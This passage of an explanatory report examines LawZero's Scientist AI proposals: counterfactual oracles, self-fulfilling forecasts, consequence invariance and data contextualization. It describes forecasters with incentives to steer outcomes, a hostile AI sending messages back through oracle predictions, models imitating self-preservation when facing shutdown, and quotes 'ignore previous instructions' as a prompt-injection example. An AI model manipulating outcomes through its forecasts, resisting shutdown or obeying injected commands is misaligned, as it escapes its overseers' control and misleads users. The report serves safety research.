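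Erasures also have to be real, and someone has to measure what happens afterwards. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must be willing to try the treatment even when the system erases the answer. A question about the next twenty years yields no reward for twenty years. And if the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Developers could need fewer erasures by training mostly on old records and using erasures only for correction. Several questions can also share one erasure.

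People whose answer is erased will also want to ask again. If they do, the first oracle has to predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that this would work, because the operators would want answers to all their questions and so would probably ask the same one repeatedly, perhaps in different words.

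A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested each oracle could instead assume that all later answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very strange world. If erasures happen 1% of the time, three in a row happen once in a million, and by then the person asking would probably be frustrated enough to behave oddly. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the rule against asking again.

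### A message from another AI

Some entries to Armstrong's contest proposed ambitious uses for a counterfactual oracle. One was to ask it to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period, so that researchers could read them before anyone wrote them. Another was to promise that after an erasure you would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message you could to your past self. The oracle would predict this message, and you could read it now.

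Commenters pointed out that somebody else might write the message. Suppose that in the world where nobody reads the answer, a hostile AI takes over during the week and writes a message designed to bring the AI into existence. An accurate oracle reproduces that message. Usually the answer isn't erased, so people read it in a world where the hostile AI doesn't yet exist. The risk comes from asking the oracle to predict text that an adversary might write, and it is present even though the oracle has no bad motive and its designers have made no mistake in the scoring.

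If the predicted week includes people reading another oracle's prediction of the following week, a hostile message could pass back through a chain of oracles from decades in the future. The commenter who raised this concluded that oracles able to give long answers would increase the risk from hostile AI.

The discussion produced several replies:

- If people stop using a seven-day oracle for seven days after any of its answers is erased, the predicted week contains no further predictions, so the chain cannot form. "Erasure insurance" could pay users for the interruption.
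- The hostile AI would have to spend resources in its own world to help itself in a world it will never see. Not every AI would do this.
- Researchers could ask about a private forum, which an outside AI would find harder to reach.

These replies make a long chain unlikely, but a hostile AI that arises within the week could still send a message back one step. Short answers help more, because a probability in whole percentage points carries less than seven bits, which is too little for a set of instructions. Many such answers could together carry more.

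### Several oracles at once

Two oracles that each ignore their own influence can still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast together, as in the two-newspaper example. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles* traces this to the random draws. If two companies each erase 1% of their answers independently, people still read the second company's answer 99% of the time when the first company's is erased, so each oracle learns from a world that the other has influenced.

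The companies could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that both answers disappear together. Two companies might manage this, but it would be hard to arrange for every developer in the world, and each would be tempted to look at its own answer while its competitors had none.

Rubi and Johannes consider changing the imagined world instead. If the oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, people in that world have a reason to build another one and ask it the same question. If it predicts a world in which nobody can build an oracle, that world may be too different from ours for the prediction to be useful, and developers can't observe outcomes in it. Third, they suggest imagining that a much simpler oracle has replaced the real one and gives out a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen after people read those probabilities.

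### Asking about every possible answer

LawZero's design takes a similar approach, but varies the imagined answer instead of supposing that nobody reads it. Fornasiere and colleagues, who credit Armstrong and O'Rourke with the idea of using counterfactual questions, ask for the probability of an event Y "if you were to output q" and repeat the question for different values of $q$. The predictor might estimate that a company has a 30% chance of making a profit if the system announces 20%, and a 60% chance if it announces 70%. Each estimate is about how people would react, and the predictor doesn't have to choose which announcement to make.

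Bengio and colleagues write such a question as

$$Q(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $x$ is the background information and $\tilde{Q}$ is the answer that the system releases. The "do" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect, and means that somebody sets the answer to $q$ from outside. Without it, the predictor might treat the answer as evidence. If you learn that a good forecaster has announced a 90% chance of profit, you may conclude that the company's accounts look healthy. If you know that somebody simply typed in "90%", you learn nothing about the accounts, but you can still expect investors to react. Bengio and colleagues accordingly require that a "do" can change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

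They also require that no training signal flow back through the released answer. To see why, consider a forecaster that does learn from the score of its published forecast $q$. Let $f(q)$ be the chance of the event after publication. The slope of the expected Brier loss, which training follows downhill, is

$$2\,(q - f(q)) + (1 - 2q)\,f'(q).$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true chance. The second measures how much the forecaster gains by changing that chance, which creates the incentive to manipulate. Engineers can delete the second term with a "stop-gradient", an instruction that makes the training program treat a quantity as a constant. Training can then settle only where the remaining term is zero, which is at fixed points, where $q = f(q)$ (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*). In the company example, a forecaster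 trained this way on published profits would start at 6, move to 7.8, then 8.9, and end at 10.5.

Deleting the second term therefore removes the reward for influence, but the fixed point the forecaster reaches still depends on where it starts. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by keeping the outcomes of released answers out of the training run. The released answer enters a training question only as a number $q$ that the program supplies. Training can improve the estimate for a given $q$, but it cannot push the predictor toward values of $q$ that lead to predictable outcomes. Each question also has a unique target, because the target is the posterior probability given that $q$.

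### How the scaffold chooses

Somebody still has to decide which number to release, and in this design the scaffold does it. It looks for a value of $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)),$$

meaning that the predictor would still give the same probability after taking account of the release. If several values qualify, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues list some acceptable ones, including how well calibrated the predictions are on the training data, how closely each candidate satisfies the equation, and which candidate has the lowest predicted risk of a named harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another, which is to pick the prediction that "commits the least about the future".

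The lowest-harm criterion is a preference about outcomes, which consequence invariance forbids in training. Bengio and colleagues allow it here because it is in ordinary code outside the predictor, where people can read it and object to it.

If no value satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but this can turn out badly. In the earlier outbreak example, the closest value is 50%, and releasing it makes the outbreak certain. In such cases, the scaffold would do better to withhold the number or report how the outcome depends on the forecast.

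The approach also depends on the predictor knowing how people would react to answers that nobody has released. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately "remains an open problem". In July, Bengio and colleagues required the predictor to answer such questions correctly and suggested ways to train it to do so. Developers could generate practice questions from fragments of causal models, or set up small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and add the results to the training data. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past, so records of how investors reacted to human analysts, for example, could help predict how they would react to an AI. None of this yet shows that a predictor can answer such questions reliably.

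### One start-up and three self-fulfilling forecasts

Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives an example for comparing the methods. A founder asks an oracle how likely a new company is to succeed, and investors will see the answer too. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 40%. A high forecast attracts money and effort, and a low one drives them away. Three forecasts would match the actual chance of success if announced: 10%, 80% and 90%. The 80% forecast is unstable, because if the oracle announced slightly less and kept updating its forecast to match the reaction, the forecast would fall to 10%.

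The table applies each method to the formula Heitzig uses for the founder's reaction. For the yes-or-no oracle, it assumes people treat "yes" like a 90% forecast and "no" like a 10% forecast.

| Method | What it reports | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on published forecasts | 0% or 100% | 5% or 95% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 31% |
| Low-bandwidth oracle, "yes" or "no" | Either | 90% or 10% |
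| Scaffold that minimizes the risk of failure | 90% | 90% |
| Scaffold that commits to the least | 80% | 80% |
| Smallest self-consistent range | 10% to 40% | Between 10% and 40% |

A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts does best by publishing one of the two extreme forecasts, which have the same expected loss of 0.05. It would exaggerate in one direction or the other, and the score doesn't determine which. The score doesn't determine the yes-or-no oracle's answer either, because the oracle is right 90% of the time with both answers. If it had even a slight preference about the company, it could choose the answer that favored that preference without losing any reward.

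The counterfactual oracle has only one best answer, so it has no such freedom. But its forecast is wrong once people read it, and in this case 40% is low enough to discourage investors.

Which of the three candidates the scaffold releases depends on its criterion. It releases 90% if the named harm is the company's failure, but would probably release 10% if the harm is something the company's product might do. Choosing the candidate that best satisfies the equation doesn't help, because all three satisfy it exactly. If "commits the least" means leaving the outcome as uncertain as possible, the scaffold picks 80%, which is the precarious candidate.

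The last row is Heitzig's own proposal, to report a range instead of a single number. A reader who hears a range may act on any part of it, so Heitzig requires the range to contain every probability that could result, and no others. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets this condition. The calculation here starts from 40%, the chance if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 40% would lead to 31%, announcing 31% would lead to 23%, and so on down towards 10%, so the range runs from 10% to 40%. This assumes that a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the individual numbers in it would.

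Without that assumption, the smallest set can have gaps. When Heitzig modelled a founder who is unsettled by vague answers, the set covered everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points above that. A variant that must include all the self-fulfilling forecasts gave 10% to 90%, which treats the optimistic and pessimistic outcomes alike but gives the founder very little information.

Heitzig proposes this as a rule for LawZero's scaffold that requires no discretion, but acknowledges that the scaffold releases a single output, not a set. The rule prevents the oracle from choosing an outcome it prefers, but the answer can still affect what happens. A founder who hears "10% to 40%" will do worse than one who hears "90%", although both answers are self-consistent.

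The range and the scaffold's choice also rely on the same estimates of how people would react. Suppose the predictor estimates that announcing 90% would give the company a 90% chance of succeeding, when the real figure is 60%. The scaffold would treat 90% as an exact solution to its equation and release a false forecast. Developers can check a counterfactual oracle by comparing its erased answers with what happened. But to check the predictor's estimate for 90%, they would have to announce 90% to many similar founders and count how many succeed.

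## How is consequence invariance defined mathematically?

Bengio and colleagues state the rule both in words that engineers can apply to training code and as a mathematical condition. The version for engineers, Requirement 3.36 in their paper, is the ban given at the start of this report. It forbids anything in the loss, the update step or the choice among checkpoints from favouring a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers.

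An auditor can find some violations by reading the code. A line that adds a bonus when customers are happy clearly breaks the rule. But the code might train the model on twice as many questions about one bank as about another. No line refers to an effect, yet errors about the first bank count more in training. The words "because of" leave it unclear whether this breaks the rule.

Requirement 5.4 defines consequence invariance mathematically, without referring to motive. Roughly, if two possible futures follow the same past and have the same probability under the prior, training must treat them alike.

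### Shuffling the future

The definition starts from complete possible worlds, each of which specifies which statements are true, which causal laws hold and how every chance event turns out. A prior gives each set of worlds a probability. The past consists of the training data, anything that might have caused them, and the causal laws. The future is everything else, including the answers the system releases.

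A consequence shuffle, written $\sigma$, is a reversible map from worlds to worlds. It must leave the prior probability of every set of worlds unchanged and keep everything in the past the same.

For example, suppose the roll of a hidden ten-sided die decides tomorrow's weather, with rain on 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the rolls 1 and 6 is a shuffle. It turns the statement "it will rain" into "the die will show 2, 3 or 6", which also has a probability of 30%. Swapping "rain" and "no rain" is not a shuffle, because their prior probabilities are 30% and 70%. Let $\sigma x$ be the statement that a shuffle $\sigma$ turns $x$ into. If the past already settles whether $x$ is true, $\sigma x$ is $x$.

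The die stands for the random noise in LawZero's causal models, where every outcome depends on its causes and on noise that is equally likely to take any value. Rearranging the noise that takes effect after a release therefore always gives a shuffle. Swapping heads and tails in selected future coin tosses only is also a shuffle. A shuffle can also swap two self-fulfilling forecasts for the same question if they have the same prior probability.

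Most shuffles are far more complicated than this. A shuffle that exchanges the failure of a bank for the failure of its rival also has to exchange their customers' losses, the newspaper reports and everything else that follows from the failures.

### Three definitions

A predictor $Q$ gives a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to a statement $y$, given background information $x$. Its shuffled version, $\sigma Q$, answers each question the way $Q$ answers the relabelled question:

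$$(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

Bengio and colleagues then define invariance for a predictor, for an objective $J$ (the loss) and for a training process $\nu$. Each equation has to hold for every shuffle:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{predictor:}\quad & \sigma Q = Q\\
\text{objective:}\quad & J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)\\
\text{training process:}\quad & \nu(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \nu(Q \to Q')
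\end{aligned}$$

Here $\nu(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one update turns the predictor $Q$ into the predictor $Q'$. Updates are partly random because the program picks its training examples at random.

If a shuffle exchanges heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year, an invariant predictor gives both results the same probability, 50%. An invariant objective may penalize a predictor that gives heads 60%, but it must penalize one that gives tails 60% by the same amount. In an invariant training process, if the next update to a predictor that gives heads 60% has a one-in-ten chance of lowering that to 58%, the next update to one that gives tails 60% must have the same chance of lowering that to 58%.

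Requirement 5.4 applies to the objective and the training process, so a half-trained predictor may still be biased. But if the random starting network is exactly as likely to be biased towards heads as to be equally biased towards tails, this remains true after every update. Training can still produce a biased predictor by chance, but it cannot reliably produce a particular bias.

Invariance has little to do with accuracy. A predictor that answers 50% to every question satisfies the first definition perfectly.

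### The posterior is invariant

LawZero wants the predictor to approach the posterior, so the posterior had better meet the condition too. Proposition 5.3 proves that it does. Let $D$ be the training data, $P_0$ the prior and $P_n$ the posterior, which is the prior given $D$. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \text{ and } \sigma x \text{ and } D)}{P_0(\sigma x \text{ and } D)}.$$

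The data belong to the past, which a shuffle doesn't change, so $\sigma D = D$ and we can write $\sigma D$ in both places:

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \text{ and } \sigma x \text{ and } \sigma D)}{P_0(\sigma x \text{ and } \sigma D)}.$$

The top line is now the prior probability of a relabelled set of worlds, namely those in which $y$, $x$ and $D$ all held before the relabelling. A shuffle preserves prior probabilities, so removing every $\sigma$ from the top line leaves its value the same. The same goes for the bottom line. Therefore

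$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(y \text{ and } x \text{ and } D)}{P_0(x \text{ and } D)} = P_n(y \mid x).$$

Data can change the posterior a great deal by making some causal laws more probable than others. But two futures that share the same past, including the same causal laws, fit the data equally well, so if the prior doesn't favour one of them, the posterior won't either.

### A preference about outcomes is not

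Claim 5.5 concerns objectives that reward a predictor for its effects. Suppose two banks, North and South, are alike in every respect that matters to the prior, and a shuffle exchanges their futures. Releasing the answers of one predictor, $Q_N$, causes a run on North. Releasing those of its shuffled version, $Q_S$, causes a run on South. The two predictors are equally accurate, each with a loss of 0.20. A trainer who has savings in North adds a penalty of 0.05 whenever North suffers the run, so $J(Q_N)$ is 0.25 and $J(Q_S)$ is 0.20. An invariant objective would give both predictors the same loss, so the objective with this penalty is not invariant.

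Bengio and colleagues offer this as an argument, not a proof. It assumes that some shuffle swaps the outcome the trainer likes for an equally probable one without changing accuracy. They expect such shuffles to exist because all future randomness comes from equally likely noise values.

This shuffle detects a trainer's preference for one outcome over another, but it cannot detect a reward for certainty. A forecaster scored on its published forecasts gains as much when a run is certain to hit North as when one is certain to hit South, so exchanging the banks leaves its loss unchanged. The version for engineers still forbids the score because it depends on what happened after the release, which is a good reason to keep both versions.

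### A walk that follows its own forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each step, the system releases a forecast $q$ of the probability that the marker will move right. The marker then moves right with probability exactly $q$, so any forecast would be correct once released. For each step, a number $u$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the marker moves right if $u < q$.

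One shuffle is a mirror. It reverses every position, replaces $q$ with $1-q$ and replaces $u$ with $1-u$. If $u$ was below $q$, then $1-u$ is above $1-q$, so every step to the right becomes a step to the left. The starting point stays at 0. The prior is unchanged as long as it treats every value of $u$, and every forecast the system might release, as equally likely. Writing $q(k)$ for the forecast at position $k$, an invariant predictor has to satisfy

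$$q(k) + q(-k) = 1.$$

One predictor steers the marker towards 3. It raises the chance of moving right from 0.5 to 0.7 whenever the marker is below 3, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the marker is above 3. Another predictor steers the marker towards 0 in the same way. The table compares each predictor with its mirror image.

| Position | Steers towards 3 | Mirror image | Pulls towards 0 | Mirror image |
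|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The predictor that steers towards 3, whose mirror image steers towards −3, breaks the symmetry at positions 1 and −1. It forecasts 0.7 at both, so the two forecasts add up to 1.4 instead of 1. Its forecasts at 4 and −4 do add up to 1, so testing only those positions would not reveal the asymmetry.

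The steering is strong. In the long run, the marker spends about 69% of its time at 2, 3 or 4. If the system always forecast 0.5, the marker would wander, typically ending up about ten places from its start after 100 steps. As with the bank runs, the steering would not show in the forecaster's record.

The other predictor holds the marker near 0 just as strongly, but it satisfies the equation everywhere, because mirroring leaves a pull towards 0 unchanged. Excluding this predictor would therefore take a different shuffle. Bengio and colleagues note that the definition gives no protection when a shuffle leaves the steering unchanged.

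In the next example, the positions form a ring, and a random draw after the release decides where the marker starts. A shuffle can change the draw and so move the whole path around the ring. An invariant predictor must treat all starting points alike, so it can't drive the marker towards any particular place.

On a ring with ten positions, a pull towards position 3 has nine counterparts, one for each other position. If the training process and the starting network are both invariant, all ten pulls are equally likely to emerge, so each has a probability of at most 10%. With a thousand positions, the limit is 0.1%. On the number line, a pull towards 3 has only one counterpart, its mirror image, so the limit is 50%.

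The protection the definition gives thus depends on how many distinct counterparts a harmful outcome has. It must also be possible to ask the predictor about each counterpart within its limit on question length. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave its analysis to others. It matters a great deal for real harms, because naming a thousand equally probable counterparts of a pandemic is much harder than rotating a ring.

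### Building an invariant objective

Trainers can make the objective invariant by asking each question and its relabelled version equally often. Suppose the predictor's squared error is 0.01 on questions about North and 0.04 on questions about South. If two-thirds of the questions are about North, its average loss is 0.02, and exchanging the banks raises this to 0.03. If the trainers ask about each bank equally often, the loss is 0.025 whether or not the banks are exchanged.

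If the prior treats the banks alike, the mathematical version also rules out the code that generates twice as many questions about one bank, whatever the trainers' reason for the imbalance. Trainers may include the many questions about harms that the guardrail needs to make good estimates, but they must give the relabelled counterparts of those questions the same weight.

An invariant objective doesn't guarantee invariant updates. A network processes "North" and "South" as different text, and one word may be more common in its data. An update that improves an answer about North could then have different side effects from the matching update about South, so exact symmetry seems unlikely in an ordinary network. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is strong and that they may eventually want a weaker one.

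They also suggest an objective in two parts, which is meant to satisfy the version for engineers:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\, \operatorname{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

$Q_{\text{past}}$ contains the predictor's beliefs about the data, their causes and the laws that explain them. $Q_{\text{future}}$ contains its predictions about what will happen, including the effects of its own answers. These predictions depend on the beliefs in $Q_{\text{past}}$. The stop-gradient, written sg, holds the beliefs constant while training improves the predictions, so errors in the predictions cannot change the beliefs.

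Suppose the data support a 20% probability that a bank is already insolvent. A run has a 90% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the correct forecast of a run is 26%. A half-trained predictor has the right belief, $a = 0.2$, but a bad forecast, $b = 0.5$. Let the loss be

$$(a - 0.2)^2 + (b - 0.1 - 0.8a)^2,$$

where the first term covers the past and the second covers the future. Without a stop-gradient, one update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the forecast to 0.452 but also raises the belief to 0.238. The predictor now considers the bank less sound, although no new evidence about its accounts has come in. With the stop-gradient, the forecast falls by the same amount and the belief stays at 0.2.

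Further training would correct both numbers here. A network that cannot fit everything at once might instead end up with an account of the past that is partly shaped by what improves its forecasts. The stop-gradient is supposed to prevent training from favoring an explanation because of what would follow from it.

The construction assumes that the same causal laws govern the past and the future, because the second part of the objective can take its laws only from the past. It is unclear whether the construction meets the mathematical condition, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed this.

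### Limits of the definition

The definition depends on the prior. Suppose the prior gave probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that steer the marker towards 3. The mirror would map these worlds to worlds with a prior probability of zero, so it would no longer be a shuffle. The posterior would itself give 0.7 at position 1, and the steering predictor would satisfy the invariance condition. Bengio and colleagues use a similar case to show that the definition must be sensitive to the prior for the posterior always to count as invariant. They intend the prior to be broad and neutral, but the invariance condition cannot be used to check whether it is.

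The condition also does not cover anything the past already determines. For example, old observations and the laws of motion determine when the next solar eclipse will happen. Training should penalize a predictor for giving the wrong date, but no shuffle would reveal the error.

Testing a predictor for invariance by questioning it is also difficult. The tester has to find a shuffle, put both versions of a question into words and compare the answers. A mismatch would prove that this predictor isn't invariant, but the requirement allows imperfect predictors to answer the two versions differently. Matching answers would show invariance only for the pairs tested. And because the requirement applies to the training process, testing one finished predictor gives little evidence of whether developers met it. Developers have a better chance of proving invariance from how they constructed the objective.

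Nobody has worked out exactly how the two versions of the rule relate, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question to future work. According to Claim 5.5, an objective that breaks the version for engineers also breaks the mathematical one. The reverse doesn't hold, because an accidental imbalance in the questions breaks only the mathematical version.

### Tracing a path from prediction to score

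*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses an older method, without symmetries, that represents the situation as a causal influence diagram. Arrows show what affects what, one kind of node marks the system's decision, and another marks its utility, the score the system tries to maximize. To find out whether the system has an incentive to control something, such as a reader's opinion, one looks for a path of arrows from the decision through that opinion to the score.

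They define the incentive with a thought experiment in which the system makes the best decision, but the reader's opinion responds as if the system had made some other decision. If this changes the expected score, the system has what they call an instrumental control incentive over the opinion.

In the earlier bank example, a newspaper did best by announcing a 98% chance of a run, with an expected Brier loss of 0.02. If customers had instead reacted as if the newspaper had announced 10%, but it was still scored on its 98% forecast, its expected loss would have been 0.86. The newspaper's low loss depended on how customers reacted to its forecast, so it had an incentive to control that reaction. If a forecaster were scored on last year's records, the customers' reaction would not affect its loss.

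One half of the theorem behind the path test is easy to prove. If no path runs from the decision through the opinion to the score, then either the decision doesn't affect the opinion or the opinion doesn't affect the score, so the thought experiment leaves the score unchanged. The other half is that for every diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers produces an incentive, though other choices may not. The absence of a path therefore guarantees there is no incentive, provided the diagram is correct, but a path only shows that there may be one.

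In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) apply the method to question-answering systems. In supervised learning, the score depends on the answer and a recorded label, and no arrow leads from the answer to the label. If the label comes from events that happen after people read the answer, a path leads from the answer to the score through its effects on the world, and the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

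*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the counterfactual oracle breaks this path in one of two places, depending on the random draw. The arrows into the reward disappear when people read the answer, and the arrow from the answer to the world disappears when the system erases the answer. After an erasure, the oracle still has a reason to influence the world but no way to do so.

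To test for consequence invariance, one would draw a diagram of the whole training procedure and look for a path from a released prediction through the world to the loss, the update or the choice of checkpoint. This test closely matches the version for engineers and needs no prior or mirror images. It would flag a score based on published forecasts, which exchanging the two banks did not detect.

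However, people have to draw the right diagram. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a diagram of one gradient update would have missed how the predictor's guesses could make the next round easier and so improve its score. That path ran through the population-based selection around the updates. According to *Agent Incentives*, the diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to situations in which the causal relationships themselves change.

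The method also assumes that a finished system behaves as if it were still pursuing its training score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues therefore expect a supervised system to keep acting as if its answer had no effect on the outcome, even after release. Rubi and Johannes's argument about underspecification gives a reason to doubt this. Old records don't determine whether a predictor will ignore or exploit its own influence, and neither does a diagram of the training.

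Developers can also cut only some of the paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with political beliefs. They train a system on what its action would have achieved if the delicate part had stayed as it would have been under some default action. A news recommender would then earn credit only for clicks that readers would have made with the opinions they would have held under the default action.

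This lets a system learn from useful consequences, which consequence invariance rules out. But the trainers have to estimate what would have happened if the delicate part had not been affected, and they generally cannot determine this by experiment beyond a single time step. LawZero's stricter rule avoids the problem by cutting every path through the released predictions.

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting that path removes the agent's motive to cause the outcome, but the agent can still cause it unintentionally. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add the condition that the delicate part must be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it serious harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure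 in the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. Some things that predictions affect may well be stable in this sense, but a bank whose customers are already nervous is not, and an honest forecast could start a run.

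## What should the predictions be accurate about?

A language model trained only on a fixed collection of text already meets the main requirement of consequence invariance. It can still flatter and deceive, because people do both in writing and the model learns to predict what they write. The LawZero design therefore also has to specify what the predictions are about.

### How a text predictor picks up its authors' goals

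Suppose the training text includes thousands of fraudulent emails that promise a fortune in return for a small upfront fee. To predict these emails well, a model has to learn which reassurance usually follows a doubt and when the request for money comes. Training doesn't reward the model when a victim pays. But if someone gives it the opening of such an email and has it generate the rest, it produces a working fraudulent email. Fornasiere and colleagues say that such a model has no goals as a predictor, but that text sampled from it often shows goal-directed behaviour because the model imitates humans, who are agents.

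Bengio suggests that imitation may also contribute to self-preservation. People write a lot about staying alive and keeping control of their circumstances, so a model that continues a story about a machine facing shutdown may well have the machine resist. If the model runs as an agent with access to a computer, its continuation can be a command that the computer carries out. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Anthropic has found that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviours makes a model more likely to reproduce them.

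Text is also often false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on those pages would repeat the claim, and every extra page would make the problem harder to fix afterwards. The model would still be accurate at predicting text. If "flat" follows "The Earth is" nine times in ten, the best prediction gives "flat" a probability of 90%.

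### Recording who said what

Contextualization, which Bengio called "truthification" in his 2025 talk, rewrites the data so that every record is true. Software writes measurements, computed results and proofs as factual statements. It writes everything else as a communication act, which is a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place.

Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The contextualized record is that the FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true however the Earth is moving. Because the record includes the source, the predictor can learn how reliable the source is.

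Text that makes no claim also becomes a record that somebody said it. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello. "Torture is wrong" is handled the same way, so the designers don't have to decide whether moral statements can be true or false. But their accuracy argument covers only claims that have a definite truth value, and they don't promise convergence on moral truth.

The predictor also receives commands as records. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives only the fact that somebody wrote them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in the text an AI reads, but they leave the question to future work.

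### The hidden variable

Without an addition to this design, the predictor might learn mostly what flat-Earthers say about the Earth, and very little about its actual shape or other properties. Bengio and colleagues therefore add latent variables, which are statements whose truth can't be established from any record. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the explanation of that record must include the statement "X is true". A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes this statement along with other possible causes, such as "the author wants to attract members". The predictor then estimates the probability of each.

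Let $T$ be the statement that the Earth is flat, and $r$ the record that a certain website says so. The probability of the record is

$$P(r) = P(T)\,P(r \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(r \mid \text{not } T).$$

To explain the record this way, the predictor must assign a value to $P(T)$, which training can then correct. By Bayes' rule, each record multiplies the odds of a flat Earth by $P(r \mid T)/P(r \mid \text{not } T)$. A flat-Earth website would publish its claim whatever the shape of the Earth, so this ratio is close to 1, say 1.01. Suppose surveyors also measure the length of shadows at noon in several cities, and their results are 500 times more probable if the Earth is round. If the odds start out even, the website and the measurements together reduce the probability that the Earth is flat to about 0.2%.

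Now suppose a thousand websites make the claim. If the predictor treated them as independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply to 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, which would outweigh the measurements and raise the probability of a flat Earth to 98%. If it had learned that the pages were copied from one another, they would count for little more than one page, and the probability would stay near 0.2%. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that contextualized data remove the danger, because each new page only gives the predictor more information about the people who write such pages. Contextualization does supply the information needed to tell these cases apart, but the danger remains if the predictor doesn't use it.

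The Explainer also helps after training. Suppose someone asks whether a non-stop flight from Sydney to Santiago can take less than 14 hours. The network can answer directly, which is fast but may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Or the Explainer can first propose the statement "the Earth is round", to which the predictor gives a probability of 99.8%. The predictor also estimates a 95% chance that the flight is possible if the statement is true and 1% if it is false, since the usual flat-Earth map puts the two cities very far apart. The answer is the weighted average, about 95%. For harder questions, the system samples several sets of statements and averages the results.

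Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the Explainer, the component that proposes statements as explanations, to be neutral, because the predictor checks its proposals. If the predictor were perfect, the choice of statements would make no difference, because averaging over any of them would give the same probability. But an imperfect predictor's errors would go uncorrected if the Explainer kept proposing irrelevant statements.

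### Asking for an estimate instead of an imitation

The two kinds of record let users ask a question in two ways. The predictor might give "the Earth is flat" a probability of 0.2% and "the Flat Earth Society will state next year that the Earth is flat" a probability of 99%, and both answers can be accurate. The factual form is meant to get the predictor's own estimate, whatever a person would say. An ordinary language model doesn't separate the two questions this clearly, so its answer may depend on who seems to be speaking in the text so far.

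The predictor can still be used to imitate. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could rebuild an ordinary language model from its answers by giving it the beginning of any text and asking how probable each possible next word is. Anyone can therefore still get the fraudulent emails by asking for them. Bengio thinks that developers who ask what an agent would do to reach a goal are knowingly building an agent, and that others can avoid the risk by not asking.

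A factually worded question can still be about what an agent would do. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what, "factually", an expert chemist would do to make LSD. They therefore suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse any about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction could rule out many useful questions, since much of economics and politics is about what people will do.

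### Who decides what counts as a fact?

The software has to sort the data cautiously, because a false statement entered as a fact is very hard to correct. The posterior is conditioned on the data, so if the software filed "the Earth is flat" under facts, that statement would have probability 1, and the predictor would have to explain away the surveyors' measurements. The software therefore treats doubtful items as communication acts.

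LawZero's examples are inconsistent about which statements count as facts and which as claims. In the talk, Bengio put claims in scientific papers in the same category as tweets. The July 2026 paper also treats published theories as claims, so that the predictor may doubt a scientific consensus, but it lists "the Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact. *The Case for Scientist AI* counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. A strict rule that treated everything in a paper as a claim would leave few facts, since most measurements reach a dataset through a paper, but a looser rule could lead the predictor to treat current scientific mistakes as certain.

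Someone could also attack the sorting software. When an audience member raised this, Bengio replied that developers would have to secure the pipeline, for instance by checking that a page really came from the site listed as its source. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization does not rule out such attacks.

### Do facts explain what people say?

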